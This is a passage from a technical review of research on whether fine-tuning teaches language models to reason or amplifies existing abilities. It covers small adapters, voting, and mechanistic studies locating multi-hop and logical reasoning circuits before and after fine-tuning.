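Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without touching the weights. They gave each copy a random set of token preferences, a fixed bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary, and again selected the best copies and let them vote. For comparison, they also let the unchanged model vote over ordinary random samples. These are the scores for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in percent:

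| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the original model | 66.6 | 87.5 | 63.3 | 38.0 |
| Random weight changes, selection and voting | 91.7 | 89.8 | 80.7 | 48.3 |
| Random token preferences, selection and voting | 90.7 | 91.9 | 81.3 | 52.5 |
| Voting alone | 92.1 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 49.8 |

Voting alone accounts for most of the improvement in this model, although selecting the best copies mattered more in weaker ones. Dufour and colleagues' results show that the gains do not require useful models close to the pretrained weights, but do not rule out that such models exist. Even if they are common, they may be hard to find. Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, searched for them along a few directions in a 7-billion-parameter model. On Countdown, this did better than ordinary random search in two of four tests and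 worse in the other two.

### Training a handful of numbers

Researchers can also find out how large a change is needed by limiting its size in advance. An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers added to a frozen model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. It performed as well as models trained from the same base by updating all the weights.

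In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a far smaller adapter, with only 13 parameters, on a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters and reached 91% on GSM8K. On harder benchmarks, including AIME, they achieved 90% of the usual improvement with a thousandth of the usual number of trainable parameters. This worked only with reinforcement learning. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, perhaps because it also has to teach the model the wording of the example solutions.

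Other teams train one vector per layer and add it to the residual stream. *Label-free steering* (2026) reports that Sinii and colleagues trained such vectors by reinforcement learning and matched full training. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trains a vector for each of 16 layers in Qwen3-4B, a total of 40,960 numbers, or about 0.001% of the model. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that an adapter of this kind with 0.04% of the model's parameters outperformed LoRA by up to 3.2% in reinforcement learning.

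Such simple changes can be enough even though ordinary training produces updates of nearly full rank. Rank counts every independent direction, however weak, so a high-rank update can still have a mostly simple effect. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained updates without any limit on rank and measured what they added to the activations. Although the updates had a high rank, 95% of their effect, measured by squared size, was a shift that was the same for every input.

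They then trained the constant shift directly, as one vector per layer. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, mostly on knowledge and common sense, average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% before training. Since the vector is the same for every input, the frozen model must compute every difference between answers.

### What a small change can add

The thirteen numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so nearly everything needed for the 91% must already have been in the frozen model. The model could probably have reached much of that score without the training, since a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in Gan and Isola's experiments scored 79.8% on GSM8K before any such training. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that reinforcement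 learning selects among abilities the model already has rather than teaching new ones. It reports that an adapter with under 0.5% of a model's parameters, trained on just 100 problems, can match a model trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH-500.

This is good evidence against acquisition on these benchmarks, but it doesn't distinguish amplification from composition. A change to the weights affects every token, so even a very small adapter might make each step reliable enough for the model to complete long procedures built from skills it already had.

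A small change can also store new content, as long as the content is short. Gröger and colleagues taught models arbitrary rules that pretraining could not have covered, such as a cipher for the first letter of a word. Training one constant vector per layer worked as well as LoRA. But keeping only the constant part of a trained LoRA adapter preserved 74% of the gain on the arbitrary rules and 92% of the gain on simple operations that the model could already perform, such as repeating the last word of the input. New content seems to depend more on changes that vary with the input.

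Changing many weights doesn't mean a model has learned much, either. SFT alters nearly every weight, yet training on a thousand worked solutions can improve a model mainly by getting it to use what it already knows. How many weights change depends on the learning rate, their number format and the style of the training text, and none of these measures how much the model has learned.

The most informative test would be a task on which the base model fails even after thousands of attempts, such as the longer problems in the rewrite-grammar experiment. If training only a few parameters were enough to solve it, the base model would mostly have needed to use its existing skills differently. Gan and Isola leave a similar question open for random weight changes. Their gains level off as models grow and as they try more randomly changed copies, so further progress may require a more structured search,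 farther from the pretrained weights.

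## Locating multi-step reasoning inside the network

The success of very small adapters suggests that pretrained networks already contain most of what they need to reason, but the number of changed weights does not show where in the network reasoning happens or how it works. The most complete answers come from very small models trained on a single task.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in trees, which are sets of nodes that branch out from a single root. The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the connections (edges) of a 16-node tree, then names a goal and the root. The model has to output the nodes on the path from the root to the goal without writing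 out intermediate steps. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

At every fork, the model has to know which branch leads to the goal. Searching down from the root would mean trying both branches, but every node has only one parent, so searching up from the goal never requires a choice. The model learned to search upwards. Suppose the path is 7 → 3 → 12 → 9, where 7 is the root and 9 is the goal. To choose the first step, the model does the following in one forward pass:

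| Layer | What the attention head does | Nodes now stored at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | links each edge's end node to its start node, and copies the goal to the last position | 9 |
| 2 | finds the edge that ends at 9 | 9, 12 |
| 3 | finds the edge that ends at 12 | 9, 12, 3 |
| 4 | finds the edge that ends at 3 | 9, 12, 3, 7 |

The climb has reached the root through node 3, so the model outputs 3. It then runs again to choose the next node. The researchers call the heads that do these lookups deduction heads. Each one climbs a single edge, and the first layer only prepares the information. A model with L layers can therefore climb at most L − 1 edges in one pass, which is five for this six-layer model.

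To test this account, they ran the model on pairs of trees that shared a node at a given position, for example two edges above the goal, but differed elsewhere. They then replaced the layer 3 head's output in one run with its output in the other. If the head's output encodes only that node, the replacement should not hurt performance. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

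On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the results at positions whose own tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, which the researchers call register tokens. If the last position stores the path from node B to the goal and a register token stores the path from A to B, the model can join the two. Overwriting the register tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges and little effect at five, but it clearly hurt performance on longer paths. As a fallback, the last two layers make an informed guess by favouring children of the current node that have children of their own.

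A transformer can make up for the missing layers by writing out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task in one-layer transformers that write a chain of thought. These models first write the path from the goal up to the root, then reverse it.

### Questions that need two facts

Large language models face a similar problem when they complete a sentence such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" without writing out the intermediate steps. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the item that links two hops, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity.

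In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For the first hop, they replaced another singer's song title in the prompt with "Superstition" and checked whether the model's activations pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder. This happened in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the second hop, they strengthened that internal signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in about 60% of cases.

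Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rate varied widely by question type, exceeding 80% for up to 23% of the 52 types. Larger models did better at the first hop but not at the second.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each hop happens, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To read an activation, they copied it into a second prompt that describes well-known names and let the model continue. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the activation encoded him. They looked for the bridge entity, here Lennon, at the last token of "Imagine" and for the answer at the end of the original prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable. The wrong answers are cases where the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine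 them.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Final answer, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared before the answer. Blocking attention between the two positions, along with other tests, suggested that the information usually moved from one to the other in the middle layers.

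The researchers suggest that models often fail because they complete the first hop too late. The model must then look up the second fact in the remaining layers, which may not store it. To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and reran each prompt. This method, called back-patching, lets the model use its earlier layers again. It produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position.

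Those figures are an upper limit, because the researchers counted a case as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some repairs may be due to chance. Timing also cannot explain every wrong answer, since in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on average when the answer was wrong.

Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer with part of the question missing, to rule out shortcuts that link the first item directly to the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues went further and left out questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which removing such shortcuts cut performance to about a third.

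Teaching models invented facts ensures that they did not see the answers in pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning but could combine one invented fact with one they already knew. The models can therefore do some real two-hop reasoning, but learning two facts does not guarantee that they can combine them.

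### Newer models

Circuit tracing shows in more detail how a model reaches a single answer. Researchers replace the MLP layers, which are hard to interpret, with an approximation built from readable features, then map how those features influence one another on the way to the answer. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how a feature for Michael Jordan and one for sport can combine into a feature for basketball.

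In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied two-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so one answer can draw on both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

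Models released in 2025 can sometimes answer three-hop questions without writing any steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions this way, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. The newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so this ability does not improve with every release.

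If every hop were equally reliable and independent, a model that scored 60% on two hops would get each hop right about 77% of the time and score about 46% on three. The same calculation predicts 17% on three hops for Opus 4. Both models scored lower than predicted. The third hop may be harder because it must be computed in the layers left after the first two, but the three-hop questions may also involve less familiar facts. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

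### How a two-hop circuit forms

To see how this ability develops, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. There were 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 single facts. They set aside 5% of these so that the model would see them only individually during training, never as part of a two-hop fact. They combined the other 95% into two-hop facts, used some for training and kept the rest for testing.

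After about 14,000 training steps, the model was more than 99% accurate on the training facts, both single-hop and two-hop, but its accuracy on new two-hop facts had never risen above 9.2%. When the researchers continued training, that accuracy climbed to nearly 100%, after roughly 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to learn the training set. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

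By tracing the activations during this period, they found that the model first memorised each two-hop fact separately, then developed a circuit in which the layers up to layer 5 find the bridge entity and the layers above look up the second fact. With nine two-hop training facts for each individual fact that could appear in them, memorising means storing 40,000 individual facts and 342,000 combinations. The circuit needs at most two copies of the individual facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, or 80,000 in all. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need less storage, such as this circuit. Stronger weight decay made the circuit form sooner.

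The proportion of two-hop facts also mattered, while the total amount of data hardly did. With 18 two-hop facts for every single-hop fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished learning the training set. Pan and colleagues cite work suggesting that ordinary text often has too few such combinations for this process to start, and that adding artificial ones helps. They also cite evidence that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, although starting with easier examples considerably reduces the amount.

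The circuit never worked on the 5% of facts that the model had seen only on their own, even after 2 million steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with mixed cases and found that only the second fact mattered:

| First fact seen in combinations | Second fact seen in combinations | Could the model combine them? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes, after long training |
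| no | yes | yes, later still |
| yes | no | no |
| no | no | no |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the upper layers having no copy of a fact that never served as a second hop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain why learning the fact on its own does not create that copy. When the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5. The upper layers only have to convert it into an output token, so they never learn to look the fact up. In support of this, they found that a linear formula could predict almost everything the upper layers did on single-fact questions, but much less of what they did on two-hop questions.

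If that is right, the model should improve when it can use its lower layers twice. The same team shared weights between the lower four layers and the upper four, so the second hop went through the same computation as the first. This looped model could combine facts in all four cases. Back-patching and written steps have a similar effect in a model that is already trained.

### Planning before the first written step

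Models that write out their reasoning may do part of it before they start writing. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Grade-School Math and the Hidden Reasoning Process*, trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial word problems that mention many quantities but require only some of them for the answer. Probes trained on the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything, could identify which quantities the solution would need. The model's solutions also contained few unnecessary calculations, which suggests that it used this information. The written chain of thought is therefore an incomplete record of the reasoning even when every step is correct, because the model had already chosen what to calculate before writing it.

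### Heads that choose the next deduction

Studies of larger models have looked at how a network chooses each written step. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) tested five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. The models were given a few solved examples and lists of facts and rules, such as "A is true" and "if A, then D", and had to write out a chain of deductions in a fixed format. Their predictions were least certain at three points: choosing a fact to use, deciding whether to add another fact, and choosing a rule.

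To find the heads responsible, the researchers prepared pairs of prompts that differed in one fact or rule, so that the right choice changed. They copied the output of selected heads from the original run into the altered run and calculated

restored share = (d_patched − d_altered) / (d_original − d_altered)

where d is the model's score for the original choice minus its score for the altered one. If d is 4 in the original run, −2 in the altered run and 3 after copying, those heads restore 5/6, or 83%, of the original preference.

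Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Copying the 30 most important heads for each decision restored nearly all of the preference when the model chose a fact or a rule. The same proportion of heads, about 3%, was enough in the other models. For the decision to stop adding facts, copying the most important heads restored 60% to 85% of the preference. One head in Llama accounted for about 30% of the effect when the model chose a rule.

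When the researchers set the output of the heads linked to the three decisions to zero, about 3% of all heads, the models' accuracy on the artificial problems fell almost to zero. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage, even when they came from the same layers. Without the decision-linked heads, the models still wrote text in the correct format, but their deductions made no sense. Accuracy also fell sharply on two established logic benchmarks, including when the models reasoned in ordinary sentences.

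The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers than the heads that made the decisions, and they were much harder to identify. Removing the most important ones often had little effect, apparently because other heads, known as backup heads, had read the same information.

Setting a head's output to zero can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to logic, because later layers never receive such input in normal use. This may partly explain why removing all three groups of heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though by less than on logic. The random removals partly control for this, since they disturb the network in the same way. But the logic heads have unusually strong effects, so removing them may disturb later layers more than removing average heads does.

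### True or false in a single pass

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies how models solve logic problems without writing out steps. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for the value of C. The model must answer only "True" or "False". The team tested 11 rules of logic on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen3 models.

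They removed the information in one part of the prompt at a time, layer by layer. The facts mattered most in early layers, the definition in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the definition came before the facts, so it does not simply follow the order of the text. Information tended to gather at the last token of each part, much as the tree model gathers its path at the last position. On harder rules, the models also relied more on the original facts in late layers.

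The researchers also identified three kinds of attention head, which separate the parts of the prompt, carry information to the end of each part, and look up the stated truth values. The heads divided cleanly into these groups only in Qwen3. Replacing the output of 64 lookup heads in Qwen3-14B with average values lowered the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 74 percentage points, while doing the same to 64 heads outside the three groups changed it by only 4 points. In Mistral, replacing heads outside the groups also seriously harmed performance. In Llama, which answered only about 60% of these questions correctly before any heads were replaced, all three groups had similar effects.

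This analysis covers only cases where a model correctly answered both the original question and a version with the opposite answer. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B did so about 75% of the time, while Llama and Mistral did so 35% to 38% of the time. Independent guesses would get both right 25% of the time, so many of the Llama and Mistral cases may be lucky guesses. That could be one reason their heads seem less specialised.

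### Middle layers and repeated layers

Two other 2026 studies tried to locate reasoning in general rather than one kind of step, and their results point to different parts of the network. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded how strongly each attention head responded as models solved school word problems. They scored pairs of heads by whether the two together predicted the next step's activity better than either did alone. The high-scoring heads, which they call composition-oriented, were mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3, Llama and Gemma 3 models.

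These scores come from only ten problems and reduce each head's output to a single number per token, so they do not show what the heads compute. In a more informative second test, the researchers showed the models patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. A probe trained to recognise the rule with one set of words worked best on the other set when it used the middle layers, where the words were harder to recover. In Gemma 3 12B, removing composition-oriented heads lowered accuracy on word problems more than removing random ones.

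Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, tried repeating layers instead of removing them. The model runs a block of three to five neighbouring layers twice in a row, with no new weights and no training. Panuganti's method predicts from activation statistics which blocks are worth repeating. In all nine models tested, it picked one block in roughly the first quarter of the network and another near the end. The table shows the effect of repeating a block on 250 questions in mathematics, logic and dates:

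| Model | Parameters | Normal | With repeated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Mistral | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% |

Panuganti concludes that repeating layers helps small models and harms larger ones. The evidence is thin, because a gain of 0.4 points amounts to one question and a loss of 1.6 points to four. On a separate reasoning test, repeating three early layers raised Mistral's accuracy from 29.4% to 70.6%, but those percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of only 17 questions.

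Panuganti calls these blocks "reasoning circuits", but the results do not show that reasoning happens there. Repeating a block may help because the block can process its own output without disrupting later layers. Layers that transform information heavily could be essential for reasoning and still harm performance when run twice. In Qwen2.5-7B, repeating layers close to the late block kept the score on a small reasoning test at 100% but lowered the mathematics score by 33 points, so the effect of repetition is weak evidence by itself. Panuganti's results are therefore compatible with the finding about middle layers.

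### How location depends on task and size

The order of the steps is more consistent across studies than their location. In the tree model, the two-hop circuits and the logic tasks, layers that collect information come before layers that use it. The exact layers depend on the task, even in similar models. In LLaMA 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at around layer 9 and the final answer at around layer 14. In Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, Nguyen and colleagues found important heads for matching rules to facts at layers 13 and 14, and for choosing a rule at layers 17 and 28.

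A deeper model finishes the first step at a later layer, so it does not keep all its extra layers for further steps. LLaMA 3 70B has two and a half times as many layers as the 8-billion-parameter version, and it identified the bridge entity about three times as deep, at layer 27. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found no improvement in the second hop as models grew. Gemini 3 Pro's results on three-hop questions show that some newer models have at least partly overcome the problem, but nobody outside Google can check whether they did so through depth, training data or something else.

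Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, artificial prompts, because researchers need pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one fact. The prompts in the logic studies list every rule the model might need. In an ordinary mathematics problem, the model also has to come up with a useful rule and determine that it applies, and the heads that select a rule from a list may not be the ones that do this. Most of the studies also focus on attention heads. Chen and colleagues identified the layers where MLPs mattered for their logic questions, but not what the MLPs computed there.

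## Comparing the network's internals before and after fine-tuning

Most studies of where reasoning happens examine one finished model, so they cannot separate what pretraining built from what fine-tuning added. To separate the two, researchers run the same internal tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version. If the amplification view is right, both versions should reach their answers through much the same components.

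### A thin layer over an intact ability

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studies small models that count letters in a string. In one experiment, 999 of every 1,000 counting examples in pretraining involved counting a's, and one involved counting b's. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b's on strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one, and it seems to have learned to do that. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting a's and got worse at the new task. They call this kind of small, removable addition a wrapper.

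They also pretrained models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. One of these models wrote twists in only 12% of its stories, the same share as a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share rose to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the other. Nearly all the published percentages are consistent with samples of only 16 stories, so this difference alone is weak evidence. But the loss curves support it, since models pretrained on twists learned them much faster during retraining.

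Fine-tuning can therefore hide an ability without deleting it. But in the counting experiment, the model could take a shortcut that used its old ability. In a related test, a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut did change which letters the model attended to. The models were also very small, and their tasks needed little or no multi-step reasoning.

### A circuit that grew

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for a similar effect in Llama-7B, an early Meta model, and three fine-tuned versions of it. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "the apple is in box F", and then asked what one of them contained. They found 72 attention heads that were enough for the base model to do this as well as usual. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the outputs of all the other heads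 with their averages and leaving the MLP layers in place.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit accounts for 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence that fine-tuning strengthens what is already there. But the original heads alone achieved only 6 or 7 of the 16 points of accuracy gained through arithmetic training. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

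The heads kept the same functions in every version of the model, finding the position in the prompt where the right box appears and then fetching the object from there. Copying the circuit's activations from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B improved accuracy, mainly because the copied activations carried better information about that position. Fine-tuning therefore improved the existing heads and added more heads to the circuit. These results cover a single lookup in one forward pass after supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show how reinforcement learning changes a long solution.

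### The same layers stay critical

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, tested larger and newer models on mathematics. They used four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one trained by reinforcement learning. They switched off one layer at a time by setting all its weights to zero, so that the residual stream passed through it almost unchanged.

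Removing certain layers lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 60% to 80%. The most important were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23, so the damage was not a general loss of language. The first layers also mattered, but without them the models could not write coherent text. The same layers were critical in all four versions and at every level of difficulty.

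On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, removing a layer reduced performance by at most 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out. Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning needs specialised layers that form during pretraining. The contrast may also have a simpler cause. If removing a layer lowers the reliability of each step from 99% to 90%, the success rate falls by the same amount for a one-step answer, but from 90% to 35% for a ten-step solution. Long solutions would therefore magnify small differences between layers, even if no layer were specialised for mathematics.

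### No deeper computation in each pass

A fine-tuned model might use more of its layers productively, even if the most important ones stay the same. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), by Csordás, Manning and Potts, found that the second half of a network mostly refines results from the first half. In arithmetic, the network did not use more layers for later steps of a calculation than for earlier ones.

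Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured effective depth in Qwen2.5 models and their versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One of their measures compares what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the stream already contains. A layer is erasing information if the two point in opposite directions, and strengthening existing information if they point the same way. The effective depth is the layer at which the average changes from erasing to strengthening.

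| Size | Layers | Base, GSM8K | Distilled, GSM8K | Base, AIME 2024 | Distilled, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 42 | 46 | 46 |

Distillation made no consistent difference, and the models did not use more depth on harder problems than on easy ones. The researchers attribute the distilled models' better reasoning to longer chains of thought rather than more computation per token. This fits the theory that writing out steps lets a model get around the limit of a fixed number of layers.

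The paper describes its measures as somewhat unstable. One of the other measures put the effective depth of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model at layer 1 on GSM8K, compared with layer 22 for its base model. The comparison includes no model trained only by reinforcement learning. It shows the point where a network changes from building results to refining them, and that point could stay the same even if fine-tuning changed what the earlier layers build.

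### Attention heads that appear during fine-tuning

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked at individual attention heads and reached a different conclusion. They estimated how strongly each connection between components affected the output and kept the strongest connections as the model's reasoning circuit. They call a head "emergent" if it is in the circuit after fine-tuning but not before. Such a head may have been active in the base model too, but with connections too weak to make the cut-off.

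In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT on worked solutions added many attention heads to the circuit, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. With GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and only a few remained at the end. SFT and GRPO differed less clearly in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO also added many heads after 500 steps. Park and colleagues suggest that a base model weaker in mathematics needs broader changes.

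To test whether emergent heads matter, they switched off 5 to 10 of them in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion, intact | 1.5 billion, heads off | 7 billion, intact | 7 billion, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 18.6 | 17.1 | 35.3 | 35.8 |
| AMC competition | 66.2 | 59.0 | 81.9 | 78.3 |

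The smaller model got worse on every test, but the larger one improved on three of the four. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the AIME scores changed by between one and four problems. Switching off heads that the smaller model used for factual recall lowered its scores far more, to zero on all four tests.

Switching off about ten emergent heads had a larger effect in the model trained with SFT, lowering scores on every benchmark, often to near zero. But this training had introduced more errors than it removed, so the model had come to depend on the new heads while getting worse overall. The heads that emerged with GRPO are just as hard to interpret. Amplifying one group of them by 30% in the base model raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from 56 to 60, but halving their output raised it to 63.

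The choice of prompts is another concern, because the team found the circuits by contrasting typical beginnings of answers from the two kinds of model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the". Some emergent heads may therefore reflect the style of a reasoning model's opening more than the reasoning that follows.

Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a long chain of thought, so Park and colleagues could compare the two modes without changing any weights. They found no heads that worked only in the thinking mode, which suggests that long reasoning does not depend on separate components, at least in this model. The direct mode used many extra heads, and switching some of them off raised its AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6 but lowered its AMC score from 67.4 to 61.4.

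### How both findings can be true

The same layers can stay important while new heads emerge, because each layer contains many heads. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so switching off layer 23 removes 28 heads and an MLP. If the model relied on one of those heads before fine-tuning and three afterwards, the layer would be critical both times. The circuit for finding objects in boxes similarly grew from 72 heads to 175, while its overall method stayed the same. Park and colleagues also found that about two thirds of the heads and all of the MLP layers in the base model's circuit remained after distillation.

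A critical layer also isn't necessarily the source of the improvement. When researchers trained one steering vector per layer, they found that the gains were spread across the network, according to the survey by Hu and colleagues. Layer 23 could be essential to every version of Qwen even if the versions differed mostly because of other layers.

Nobody has checked this directly by switching off individual attention heads in all eight models that Nepal and colleagues tested. The evidence on heads is also narrower than the evidence on layers. Park and colleagues could follow heads during training only in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and both studies tested reasoning almost entirely on mathematics.

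### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning without changing the base model's weights. They used nine pairs, each a base model and a "thinking model" trained from it.

First, they identified the kinds of step that thinking models take. They averaged each model's activations within each sentence of its solutions and trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages, limited to a few features, usually 5 to 15. Since so few features must describe every sentence, each tends to capture a broad type of step, such as checking a result. A language model then named each type. Five autoencoders trained from different random starts on one model's solutions found mostly the same features, with an average match of 93%.

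The researchers next found a steering vector in the base model for each type of reasoning step. They ran the thinking model's solutions through the base model and marked the tokens where the two models would have continued differently. The autoencoder assigned a step type to each of these points. The researchers then adjusted the vector for that type until adding it to the base model's activations made the thinking model's next token more likely. A small network learned how strongly to apply the vector each time.

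Finally, they ran both models side by side on new problems as a combined system, or hybrid. When both models predicted the same next token, the hybrid used it. When the models disagreed, the researchers used the autoencoder to identify which type of step should come next from the thinking model's activations. They then added the corresponding vector to the base model's activations and used the token it predicted.

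The table gives accuracy on MATH-500. The last column gives the share of the gap between the base and thinking models that the hybrid closed, averaged over MATH-500, GSM8K and another set of math problems.

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% |
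| ORZ-7B | reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% |
| ORZ-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% |
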